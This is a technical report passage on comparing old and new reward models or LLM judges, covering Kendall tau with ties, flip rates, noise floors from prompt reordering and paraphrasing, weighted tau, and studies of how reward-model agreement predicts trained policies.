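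The last column uses the accuracy measure that Deutsch and colleagues proposed. It is (C + T_both) divided by all pairs, so a metric gets credit for a tie when the human ratings tie too. Because finely graded metrics almost never produce exact ties, they also use tie calibration, which counts score differences up to a threshold as ties and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. The threshold did not always carry over to other data, and it doesn't produce a consistent ranking. With a threshold of 1, for example, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 don't tie with each other.

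The accuracy formula works well for comparing an old and a new reward. It is always defined, and it gives the share of pairs on which both rewards agree, whether on a preference or a tie. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, it is 4/6. Tie calibration is unsuitable here because choosing the threshold that maximizes agreement would understate the change. The accuracy also needs a baseline, because a scorer that ties every pair still scores the share of pairs that are tied in the scores it is compared with. In the English-German data, this baseline was 0.534, and the best metric scored 0.605.

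The shared task later used this accuracy, but *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, which Deutsch co-wrote, objects that, like tau, it ignores the size of differences. On 2024 English-German data, the accuracy ranked a deliberately handicapped metric, which was given only the translation and not the source text, 6th out of 26. On 2023 data, it ranked two further rounds of human ratings 5th and 8th, behind several automatic metrics. The paper's alternative computes Pearson's correlation on the score differences between translations of the same sentence, pooled over all sentences. It moved the handicapped metric down to 16th and the human ratings up to 1st and 2nd.

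These comparisons depend on assumptions about which scorers should rank high, and the alternative shares Pearson's sensitivity to extreme scores. The alternative also measures something different. A developer who wants to know whether a reward change altered any preferences needs a measure that counts small reversals, even if a second measure is needed to show how much they matter.

### What to state about ties

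When responses can tie, a report of tau and the flip rate should include the version of tau used and the rule for breaking ties for first place. It should also give the share of pairs tied under only the old reward, only the new reward and both, and the share of scenarios with a tie for first place under either reward. If tau is undefined for some scenarios, the report should include how many there are, which reward's ties cause this and whether the mean omits them or counts them as 0.

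The report should also state any rounding or tie threshold. Publishing the five pair counts and the two sets of top responses for each scenario lets readers recompute the results under a different convention. Exact ties are the easy case because they are visible in the scores, but all of these formulas treat a difference of 0.01 between two responses as a clear preference, even if running the judge again would reverse their order.

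## Reordered prompts: flips that occur when the reward has not changed

The top-ranked response can change between an old and a new reward even if the reward change had no effect. A language-model judge may sample its verdicts at random, the hardware may round differently, or the responses may appear in a different order in the prompt. The noise floor is the tau and flip rate that result from measuring the same reward twice. A flip rate of 12% is good evidence of changed preferences if the noise floor is 1%, but weak evidence if it is 10%.

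### Several candidates in one prompt

A judge that scores one response per prompt can't be affected by the order of the responses. Many systems instead put several responses into one prompt. This saves computation, because the model processes the instructions and the rubric only once, and it lets the model compare the responses. But each score then depends on the whole prompt, including the other responses and their order.

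Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, measured how much the order matters. Their prompt asks for a grade from 0 to 3 for every candidate. At each candidate's place in the answer, the researchers read the probability the model gives to each of the four grades, rather than letting it write one. They then compute the expected grade and rescale it to between 0 and 1. This involves no random sampling, and exact ties are rare.

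They then score the same candidates under ten random orders. Ten rankings form 45 pairs, and the study averages Kendall tau over those pairs to get an index of order dependence:

τ-PSI = (1 − mean tau) / 2

Without ties, this is the probability that a random pair of candidates changes order between two of the ten runs. The index is 0 if reordering the prompt has no effect, and 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. Two opposite rankings would give 1, but the maximum with ten rankings is 0.56, because at most 25 of the 45 pairs of rankings can disagree about the order of any two candidates.

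### Equal quality, different selections

The main experiment ranks 100 candidate passages for each search query, which the model scores in five prompts of 20. Shuffling the passages changes both a passage's position and which other passages share its prompt. For the untrained model, position and the choice of prompt explained less than a fifth of the variation in a passage's score. Frohmann and colleagues think the rest comes mostly from the other passages in the prompt, although it may include other interactions.

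The study compares five ways of training the same small model, Qwen3-4B, to score candidates. Single-order training uses target scores from one order of the candidates, and order-averaged training uses targets averaged over ten orders. Permutation augmentation trains on shuffled copies of each prompt with the same targets, and DebiasFirst adds weights that correct for position. The study's own method, order-consistency supervised fine-tuning (OC-SFT), scores each training prompt in two orders and penalises the variance between a candidate's two scores.

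In the table, quality is nDCG, a ranking score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. It is computed on the first ten passages or, for responses, only the first one. Overlap is the number of passages that score above a fixed cutoff under both of two orders, divided by the number that do so under either. Pair flip is explained below.

| Scorer | Passages: quality | Passages: τ-PSI | Passages: overlap | Responses: quality | Responses: τ-PSI | Responses: pair flip |
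|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.439 | 0.655 | 0.345 | 0.877 |
| Single-order | 0.449 | 0.209 | 0.656 | 0.684 | 0.333 | 0.869 |
| Order-averaged | 0.455 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.693 | 0.228 | 0.724 |
| DebiasFirst | 0.454 | 0.128 | 0.759 | 0.694 | 0.228 | 0.718 |
| Permutation augmentation | 0.455 | 0.129 | 0.760 | 0.696 | 0.223 | 0.707 |
| OC-SFT | 0.459 | 0.083 | 0.835 | 0.701 | 0.201 | 0.661 |
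| Untrained, scores averaged over ten orders | 0.465 | 0.180 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.184 | 0.636 |

The five trained scorers are within 0.010 of each other in passage quality, but their overlaps range from 0.66 to 0.84. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.66 means a reshuffle replaces about 21% of the selected passages, and 0.84 means about 9%.

The quality score does not reflect this because it depends only on the order of the first ten passages, where similar passages can trade places with almost no effect on it. The cutoff applies to the passages' scores, so a tiny change in score can move a passage across it. About 22% of the passages that passed under only one order were relevant, compared with 44% of those that passed under both.

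τ-PSI is closer to the selection than quality is, but Frohmann and colleagues don't accept it as a substitute. Their reason is that it measures movement in the ranking, while the systems that use the scores produce something else, such as a filtered set, an answer or a training pair. If a new order raised every score by the same amount, tau would be 1, but more passages would pass the cutoff. If a new order only rearranged passages far above the cutoff, tau would fall and the selected set would stay the same.

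In practice, τ-PSI was still a fair guide to which scorer is steadier. Across the 15 pairs formed by six of the study's systems, τ-PSI and overlap differed on which system was more stable in a median of one pair, while quality and overlap differed in four. Tau can't show how often decisions change, and the results for responses make this clearer.

### Chosen and rejected responses

A common way to build response pairs for preference training is to take a scorer's highest-ranked response as chosen and its lowest-ranked response as rejected. Frohmann and colleagues call it a pair flip when reordering a prompt changes the chosen or rejected response. Since a change at either end of the ranking counts, the pair-flip rate is at least as high as the argmax-flip rate.

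The untrained scorer changed the training pair in 88% of comparisons between two orders. Unrelated rankings would change it in about 96%, given the four to eight responses per prompt in the five test collections. OC-SFT reduced the rate only to 66%, even though its τ-PSI of 0.201 means that 80% of response pairs keep their order. With four responses, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the training pair unless they are the middle two.

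Of the five collections, RewardBench-2 best isolates the effect of order, because its four responses fit into one prompt and a shuffle changes only their order. The pair-flip rate on RewardBench-2 was 76% for the untrained scorer and 36% for OC-SFT. The other collections have six to eight responses, which the model scores up to four per prompt, so a shuffle also changes which responses appear together. On those collections, even OC-SFT changed the pair in 65% to 82% of comparisons.

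Many of these flips changed whether the top response was right. On the four collections with a clear correct answer, the untrained scorer's top choice was correct under some of the ten orders and wrong under others for 65.4% of queries. This figure would rise if the researchers tried more orders, so it is not an argmax-flip rate, but it does imply a minimum for one. For each of these queries, if the top response is correct under k of the ten orders, then k(10 − k) of the 45 pairs of orders disagree about it, which is at least 9 pairs, or 20%. Two orders picked at random from the ten therefore produce different top responses for at least 13% of queries on average.

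Averaging the untrained scorer's scores over ten orders raised its accuracy on these four collections from 68.0% to 73.7%, mostly because of gains on two of them. But averaging took ten times the computation and still left a pair-flip rate of 64%. Scoring each response alone removes the order effect, but the model can't compare candidates. For OC-SFT, putting up to four responses in a prompt raised quality by 0.096 on a collection of mathematics problems but lowered it by 0.040 on RM-Bench, a collection of adversarial preference tests.

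Exact ties can make order effects look worse. GPT-5.4 tied nearly half of the candidate pairs. Its pair-flip rate was 49% when a fixed rule broke ties and 85% when ties went to whichever response came first in the prompt.

Fixing the order doesn't remove all the noise. When Frohmann and colleagues rescored passages with OC-SFT in the same order, the selected sets overlapped by 0.985, compared with 0.835 after a shuffle. The remaining variation came from how the software grouped prompts into batches. For this scorer, a noise floor measured at a fixed order would miss most of the instability caused by shuffling.

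### Rewording the judge's instructions

The wording of the instructions can also matter. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took judge prompts from earlier work and added four paraphrases of each, written by Claude 3 Opus and checked by people. They first measured a noise floor by running each judge five times on 100 samples with the same prompt, at a temperature close to zero, which makes the output almost deterministic. Agreement was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

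Paraphrasing reduced agreement to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or to 0.40 on average in its breakdown by type of judge. Both figures are far below the noise floor, but that floor depends on the settings. At a temperature of 0.7, repeated runs of the same prompt had an agreement of only 0.39, so a judge that samples its verdicts can be about as inconsistent across repeated runs as a near-deterministic judge is across paraphrases.

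The study also reports mean tau beside top-1 flips, as this report does, but it ranks four models by the scores a judge gives their outputs rather than ranking responses to a single prompt.

| Task | Mean tau between model rankings | Top-1 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, DailyDialog | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Dialogue, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
| Dialogue with personas | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
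| Correctness of answers, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |

The persona and summary tasks have the same number of top-1 flips but quite different taus. These numbers don't apply to rankings of responses, because each model's rank depends on an average over 100 samples, which cancels some of the noise in individual scores. A response in a scenario has only its own score. With four models, a single swap lowers tau to 0.67, so small differences between these taus mean little. The noise floor in Subasic and colleagues is for individual scores, so it doesn't measure how much the model rankings would change if the same prompt ran twice.

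### Small gaps and the bound that rules out a flip

Whether noise causes a flip depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose response A leads response B by g under the old reward, and no score changes by more than e. In the worst case, A loses e and B gains e, so A's lead shrinks to g − 2e. If g is larger than 2e, A stays ahead. The same holds against every other response, so a scenario whose top two scores are more than 2e apart can't flip.

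Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) prove the general version in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*. The order of two models can't reverse between two evaluation set-ups if their score gap in the first exceeds the sum of their score changes. If each score changes by at most e, this gives the 2e rule.

The rule also sets a minimum for tau, because any pair more than 2e apart must be concordant. In the worked example at the start of this report, the old scores were 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If no score moves by more than 0.04, tau is 1, because every gap is above 0.08. If scores can move by up to 0.06, only the first two responses are close enough to swap, so tau is at least 2/3.

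Adding the same amount to every response's score can't reorder the responses, so a tighter bound replaces 2e with the largest score change in the scenario minus the smallest, counting decreases as negative. If a new reward raises the four scores by between 0.30 and 0.35, 2e rules out a flip only for gaps above 0.70, while the tighter bound rules one out for any gap above 0.05.

Both versions need the two rewards to be on the same scale, since doubling every score moves the scores a lot without changing their order. They are also exact only for the scores already measured, because a third run could show a larger movement than the largest seen in the first two.

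### How often noise reverses a pair

Noise usually has no hard limit, so a probability is more useful than a guarantee. Suppose each new score equals the old score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The new gap between two responses then has mean g and standard deviation s√2, because the noise in both scores contributes. The responses swap if the new gap is negative, which has probability

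Φ(−g / (s√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula treats the old scores as exact. If the old run was equally noisy, the two runs disagree when exactly one of them reverses the true order. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability above, computed with g as the gap between the responses' average scores over many runs.

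| Gap | New run reverses an exact old order | Two noisy runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5s | 36% | 46% |
| s | 24% | 36% |
| 2s | 7.9% | 14% |
| 3s | 1.7% | 3.3% |

These figures are for two responses, and a flip is more likely when more responses score near the top. If the top response is one s ahead of three equally scored responses, noise in the new run puts one of the three first 45% of the time, compared with 24% when there is only one other response.

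A developer can estimate s by scoring the responses twice with the same reward and measuring how much the gap between two responses changes. Under this model, that change has a standard deviation of 2s. Using gaps also removes any shift that all the responses in a scenario share.

Some order effects consistently favour certain positions, so independent noise describes them poorly. If the first position in a prompt adds a bonus b to a response's score, swapping two responses changes their gap by 2b, always in favour of the one that moved to the front. The order then decides which response is preferred in every pair whose true gap is below b. The untrained scorer in Frohmann and colleagues' passage experiment had this kind of bias and gave higher scores to earlier positions. Rotating the responses so that each appears equally often in every position, then averaging the scores, cancels the bonus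 if it is the same for every response.

Multiple-choice tests provide evidence that flips concentrate where gaps are small. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks, asking each question once for every rotation of its answer options. A question counted as flipping if the model chose a different option under any rotation. In the typical case, a randomly chosen flipping question had a smaller gap between its two most probable options than a randomly chosen stable one 85% of the time. These gaps are between probabilities rather than reward scores, but the pattern is what the formula predicts.

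Ok and colleagues also found that combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, partly because models settled on the same wrong option. A lower noise floor makes a reward change easier to detect but doesn't make the reward more accurate.

### Measuring the noise floor beside the result

A developer needs at least three scoring runs on the same responses, two with the old reward and one with the new. Comparing the two old runs gives the noise floor, and comparing the first old run with the new run gives the result. If the new reward may be more or less noisy than the old one, for example because it uses a smaller judge, it needs a second run too.

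The two old runs should differ from each other in the same ways that the old and new runs differ, except for the reward. If the developer shuffles the responses before every run, the noise floor should include the effect of shuffling. If every run uses the same order, the two old runs should use it too, but then the result holds only for that order. Shuffling is better when the deployed system will see responses in arbitrary order.

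Subtracting the noise floor from the observed flip rate can understate the effect of a reward change, because some flips cancel out. Suppose every scenario has two responses, a reward change reverses the preference in 10% of scenarios, and noise independently reverses it in 10%. Both reversals occur in 1% of scenarios, which leaves the original preference in place, so the observed flip rate is 18%. Subtracting the 10% noise floor gives 8%, but the reward change actually reversed 10%. If noise decided every scenario at random, the flip rate would be 50% with or without a reward change, and subtraction would leave 0. The developer should report the observed flip rate and the noise floor separately.

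Splitting the flips by the old score gap is more informative. Suppose a developer finds 12 flips in 100 scenarios, with a noise floor of 10, and sorts the scenarios by the gap between the top two scores in the first old run:

| Gap in the first old run | Scenarios | Flips, old reward run twice | Flips, old reward against new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below s | 20 | 7 | 6 |
| s to 3s | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Above 3s | 50 | 0 | 4 |
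| Total | 100 | 10 | 12 |

Four scenarios in the last group flipped despite gaps that noise rarely overcomes, which suggests that the new reward had an effect that is hard to see in the totals. These four are few enough to read by hand and to score ten more times under each reward. Flips in the first group are as frequent as noise alone would produce, so they are not evidence of a reward change.

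Both comparisons should use the gaps from the same run. A large gap in one noisy run is partly luck and tends to shrink in the next, so using the same gaps means this shrinkage affects both the noise floor and the result.

### Flip cost

A count of flips gives a narrow change of winner the same weight as a decisive one. Flip cost measures how much reward is lost by keeping the old top response. It is the new reward's score for its own top response minus its score for the old one. If the new reward scores the old winner 0.8 and the new winner 0.9, the flip cost is 0.1. When there is no flip, it is 0. The average over all scenarios shows the overall loss, and the average over flipped scenarios shows how serious a typical flip is. Swaps between near-duplicate responses usually have a low flip cost.

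Flip cost is in the units of the new reward, so doubling that reward doubles it. Dividing by the typical standard deviation of the new scores within a scenario makes flip costs comparable across rewards.

Noise alone also produces positive flip costs, because a response that wins by luck has a score that is too high. In the model above, with exact old scores and a gap of s between two responses, 24% of runs flip, and their average flip cost is 0.83s. A flip cost below about s is therefore not unusual.

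A second run of the new reward solves this problem. The developer picks the new winner from the first run, then computes the score loss from the second, so luck in the first run no longer inflates it. If the reward hasn't changed at all, the score loss averages 0 over many scenarios and is negative in some.

### Intervals for a small number of flips

With 12 flips in 100 scenarios, the uncertainty is large. The standard error formula from the first section gives a 95% interval from 5.6% to 18.4%, but it works poorly when flips are rare, and with no flips at all it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval is more reliable. It contains every true flip rate for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from that true rate. For an observed rate f in m scenarios and z = 1.96, its ends are

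(f + z²/(2m) ± z√(f(1 − f)/m + z²/(4m²))) / (1 + z²/m)

For 12 flips in 100 scenarios, this gives an interval of 7.0% to 19.8%. For 120 flips in 1,000, it would give 10.1% to 14.2%. In the worked example, the interval is 3% to 19% for the four flips in 50 scenarios with large gaps, and 0% to 7% for the zero flips in the repeated old run. Because these intervals overlap, those four scenarios need more runs before anyone concludes that the reward changed their ranking.

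The noise floor and the result share the same scenarios and first run, so two separate intervals don't properly test the difference between them. A better test is to bootstrap over scenarios, as in the first section, keeping all runs of a scenario together and recomputing both flip rates in each resample. The spread of the difference shows whether the result exceeds the floor by more than chance would explain, although the difference is still not the share of scenarios that the reward change flipped. The same resamples provide an interval for flip cost.

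Extra runs don't count as extra scenarios. Ten shuffles of 100 scenarios give 4,500 comparisons between runs, but they cover only 100 prompts. Frohmann and colleagues resample collections first and then queries within them, because queries from the same collection tend to resemble each other. Adding scenarios narrows the interval but doesn't lower the noise floor. Lowering it requires a more consistent judge or averaging over several runs.

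## Reward models trained for the same job: how far their rankings agree

Replacing one reward model with another is the largest reward change that developers commonly make. The new model may be built on a different pretrained language model or trained on different preference data, or it may differ only in its random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Any of these differences can change which response ranks first.

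### One question with thousands of answers

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine came from the top twenty on RewardBench, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. All ten start from a version of Gemma 2 or Llama 3.

The prompt was "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The candidate answers were about 7,500 Wikipedia topics from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two topics at a time and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices, which the site combines into a human ranking. The study is therefore a single scenario with an unusually large number of candidates.

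Tau between pairs of reward models averaged 0.55, so two models ordered a random pair of topics the same way about 78% of the time. Between a reward model and the human ranking, tau averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Some of that gap may come from how the human ranking was produced, since the visitors who voted saw pictures, could vote by personal taste and don't represent the general population.

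Christian and colleagues name the top answer for nine of the ten models:

| Top answer | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Unconditional love | five models |
| Compassion | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
| Imagination | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
| Sports bra | GRM-Llama3-8B |
| Gödel, Escher, Bach | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B |

Ten models form 45 pairs. Ten of those pairs agree on "Unconditional love", and the remaining model can add at most one more agreement. Swapping one model for another would therefore change the top answer for at least 34 of the 45 pairs, or 76%. This is an average over pairs of models in one scenario, so it is weak evidence of the flip rate on ordinary prompts. People put "Universe" first, and its average rank among the models was 320.

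### What a single tau leaves out

The tau of 0.55 contains almost no information about the top of these rankings. About 7,500 topics form 28 million pairs, and only 4,950 of those pairs are within the top 100. If a new reward model reversed the order of the top 100 and changed nothing else, tau would fall by less than 0.001.

For the comparison with people, Christian and colleagues therefore also computed tau separately for the 100 highest-rated topics (0.19) and the 100 lowest (0.08). Both values are below the overall 0.29, as expected when the topics are close in rank and hard to separate. The difference between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because tau between unrelated rankings of 100 items has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and averaging over ten similar models only partly reduces this. Individual cases are easier to interpret. For example, people ranked "The Holocaust"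 last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher.

In another experiment from the same study, two reward models from the same developer differed widely in the answers they scored lowest. Christian and colleagues used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model reads and writes. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave them mostly to fragments of program code. The top answers also differed, with "love" first for one model and "freedom" for the other.

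Best-of-n would never return a slur or a code fragment here, so only the difference at the top would affect its output. The difference at the bottom matters if a developer uses the lowest-ranked response as the rejected example in preference training. The developer can't tell from a single tau which of these differences is present.

In the one-word data, models with similar RewardBench ranks ordered the tokens more similarly, and sharing a base model had a small additional effect. Together, these two factors explained 80% of the variation in tau across pairs of models. Developer and size had no clear effect once the analysis included RewardBench rank. However, the 45 pairs come from only ten models, so they are not independent observations.

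### A tau that gives the top more weight

A weighted tau, as mentioned earlier, is more sensitive to the top of the ranking but can't be read as a share of pairs. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, gives a pair of items ranked a and b, counting from 1, the weight

w = 1/a + 1/b

Write W_C for the total weight of the concordant pairs and W_D for that of the discordant ones. Without ties,

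weighted tau = (W_C − W_D) / (W_C + W_D)

A response usually ranks differently under the old and new rewards, so Vigna computes weighted tau once with each set of ranks and averages the two results. With ties, the denominator becomes a weighted version of the one in tau-b. SciPy provides weighted tau as `weightedtau`.

For four responses, the pair weights add up to 6.25. Swapping the top two makes one pair discordant, with a weight of 1/1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so weighted tau is (4.75 − 1.5)/6.25, or 0.52. Swapping the bottom two also makes one pair discordant, but its weight is only 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58, which gives a weighted tau of 0.81. Plain tau is 0.67 in both cases.

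| Change in ranking | Flip? | Plain tau, 4 responses | Weighted tau, 4 responses | Plain tau, 16 responses | Weighted tau, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the top two | yes | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Swap the bottom two | no | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Reverse everything below the top | no | 0 | 0.31 | −0.75 | −0.31 |

Weighted tau distinguishes a swap at the top from one at the bottom, but it doesn't replace the flip rate. With 16 responses, weighted tau is still 0.94 when the top two swap, and −0.31 when the winner stays the same and the order of the other 15 reverses.

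The gain is larger for long lists. In a ranking of 7,500 topics, the top 100 contribute 55% of the total weight, compared with 1.3% under plain tau. Vigna demonstrates this with several measures of the importance of English Wikipedia pages. Two of them, closeness and harmonic centrality, score a page by how few links separate it from other pages, and they agreed almost exactly on about 89% of pages. Plain tau between them was 0.92, but weighted tau was 0.28, because closeness also gives very high scores to nearly isolated pages. Its top 20 included a rural district and several lists of members of parliament, while harmonic centrality ranked the United States first.

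The opposite happened with the number of incoming links and PageRank, which also accounts for how important the linking pages are. The two measures had almost the same pages at the top, and their weighted tau was 0.95. Plain tau was only 0.75 because the order of obscure pages was noisy.

Weighted tau depends on how fast the weights fall with rank. Vigna found that logarithmic weights gave results too close to plain tau, and that weights falling with the square of the rank gave results too far from it. Even the recommended weights gave 0.65 between PageRank and closeness, which Vigna calls suspiciously high.

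AP correlation, by Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, is an older measure with the same aim. It assumes there are no ties, so it is a poor fit for rubric rewards. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists several others, including weighted forms of Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of scores.

### Reward models that differ only in their seed

The ten models in the 2025 study differ in many ways at once, but an older experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues isolates the effect of chance in training. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size.

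The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out preference data. Those with 3 billion parameters, the largest size, averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then sampled new summaries from a policy and recorded how often two reward models gave the same one the highest score. The table converts their figures for the largest models into flip rates. "Flip cost" is averaged over all prompts and expressed as a share of the gain under the new reward model from using best-of-n instead of a single random response.

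| Responses per prompt | Flip rate, same pretraining seed | Flip rate, different pretraining seeds | Flip rate, unrelated rankings | Flip cost, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1% | 21.9% | 50.0% | 24% |
| 4 | 25.7% | 38.2% | 75.0% | 24% |
| 8 | 34.5% | 49.7% | 87.5% | 24% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 24% |
| 32 | 50.3% | 67.7% | 96.9% | 24% |
| 64 | 56.7% | 73.8% | 98.4% | 24% |

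With two responses per prompt, mean tau is 1 minus twice the flip rate, which gives 0.72 for models that share a pretraining seed and 0.56 for models that don't. Expected tau and the share of tied pairs don't depend on the number of responses per prompt, but the flip rate does. The same two reward models, with a tau of 0.56, have a flip rate of 22% or 74% depending on how many responses the developer samples. Flip rates from tests with different numbers of responses are therefore not comparable.

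The average loss from flips stays at about 24% of the gain from best-of-n even as the flip rate more than triples. Adding candidates makes a flip more likely, but it also makes the old winner more likely to score highly under the new model.

A simple model explains why the loss is so stable. Suppose that the two reward models' scores for responses to one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ and the same spread. A response that the old model puts two standard deviations above average then gets, on average, 2ρ standard deviations from the new model. Whatever the number of candidates, the old winner keeps a share ρ of the gain that the new model's own winner would achieve. For the same distribution,

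tau = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

A tau of 0.56 gives ρ = 0.77 and a predicted loss of 23%. Models with the same pretraining seed had a tau of 0.72, a predicted loss of 10%, and a measured loss of 10% to 11%. On a second task, choosing helpful dialogue replies, models with different pretraining seeds had a tau of 0.62, a predicted loss of 17%, and a measured loss of 16% to 20%.

In these experiments, tau predicted the average loss from flips well but was a poor guide to how often the output changed. The prediction assumes that the two models agree as well on excellent responses as on average ones, and that the candidates come from the same policy as the responses used to compute tau.

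Reinforcement learning breaks the second condition because it changes the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 training steps and computed Spearman's correlation between the reward models' rankings. Agreement fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds. A Kendall tau measured on the starting policy's responses can therefore overstate how well two reward models will agree later in training.

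These models were small by current standards, and the exact percentages may not carry over to newer ones. The effect of the base model in Christian and colleagues' data is consistent with these results, although the differences between base models aren't only random. The design is still useful because a developer who retrains a reward model on new data can also retrain it on the old data with a new seed, to get a noise floor that includes the randomness of training.

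### Does agreement predict the trained policy?

The comparisons so far have been between scores, but a developer usually cares more about whether two reward models lead to different policies. Most research on this instead examines how well a reward model's agreement with some true reward predicts the quality of the policy it produces.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built an artificial setting where the true reward is known. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gives 90 pairs.

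For each combination, Wen and colleagues optimised one policy against the substitute and another against the true reward. The outcome measure is the true reward gained by the first policy divided by that gained by the second. It is 1 if the substitute works as well as the true reward and 0 if it produces no improvement. They call this a measure of regret, although higher values are better.

The experiments used two kinds of optimisation, best-of-n with 1,280 responses and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. Accuracy was the share of RewardBench response pairs that the substitute ordered the same way as the true reward. Its Spearman correlation with the outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Substitutes with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

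Wen and colleagues came closest to testing whether tau or the flip rate predicts better. They prepared five responses per prompt, computed several measures within each prompt and averaged each measure across prompts. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with the outcome.

| Agreement with the true reward | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
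| True reward of the top response, relative to the best available | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| 1 divided by the true rank of the top response | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Accuracy with only two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |

Tau and the two measures based on the top response predict the outcome about equally well, with differences no larger than the variation between repeated samples of responses. Without ties, accuracy on all ten pairs is tau on another scale, so the gap between 0.656 and 0.665 probably reflects ties or sampling. None of these measures is exactly the flip rate, but the third row is closely related to flip cost.

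Where in the ranking the two rewards agreed also mattered. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the test compared responses that the true reward ranked high with ones it ranked in the middle. For best-of-n, comparing middle-ranked responses with low-ranked ones worked best. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which pushes the policy towards responses with high true rewards. The type of prompt mattered too, as accuracy on coding prompts had a correlation of 0.72 with the best-of-n outcome on coding but only 0.24 with the outcome on mathematics.

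The experiment favours all of these measures because its ten reward models differ mainly in how noisy their labels are, whereas real replacements differ in more ways. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead, accuracy predicted the best-of-n outcome much less well than it did for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

They also found cases where similar accuracy led to different outcomes. When the model trained on unaltered labels was the true reward, stronger best-of-n selection with a substitute hardly ever lowered the true reward. When the true reward was a model trained with 15% of its labels reversed, it eventually fell for nearly all the substitutes. The normal model from the seed experiment predicts the same fraction of the gain at every n, so it can't produce such a fall. Agreement among the highest-scoring responses must have been worse than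 the overall figures suggested.

### A test with human voters

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, replaced the artificial true reward with human votes. They had nine high-performing reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, a reward model's top-scoring response became the preferred example, and a response from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained models.

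The researchers then checked which measures of the reward models had predicted the votes. Accuracy on response pairs that people had judged predicted the votes best, with a correlation of up to 0.80 when they scored each reward model by its weakest prompt categories. Kendall and Spearman correlations had almost no relation to the votes.

Frick and colleagues had each reward model score responses from 20 language models, combined those scores into one ranking of the 20 models, and compared that ranking with the human one. Errors on single responses can cancel out in a ranking of models, as in the paraphrasing experiment, so this Kendall correlation doesn't test tau within scenarios and isn't evidence against using it there.

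The ranking of the 20 language models by Athene-RM-70B, one of the reward models, had a tau of 0.82 with the human ranking. But on individual prompts, it agreed with people on 66.6% of response pairs, which corresponds to a tau of only 0.33. Of the measures in this study, pairwise accuracy is the closest to tau within scenarios, and it predicted the votes best.

The sample also has only nine reward models, so a measured correlation of 0 has a 95% interval from about −0.66 to 0.66, and one of 0.80 has an interval from about 0.29 to 0.96. The second interval doesn't adjust for 0.80 being the highest of many correlations the researchers computed. They used only one base model and one training method, and they caution that other methods may require different things of a reward model.

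Both studies measure agreement with a target, while a developer replacing a reward model measures agreement between two imperfect rewards. Two such rewards can have a high tau and share mistakes, or have a low tau and be equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues found shared mistakes even among models with different pretraining seeds. After reinforcement learning on the summarisation task, policies wrote much longer summaries whichever reward model they were trained on, and averaging the models' scores did not prevent this.

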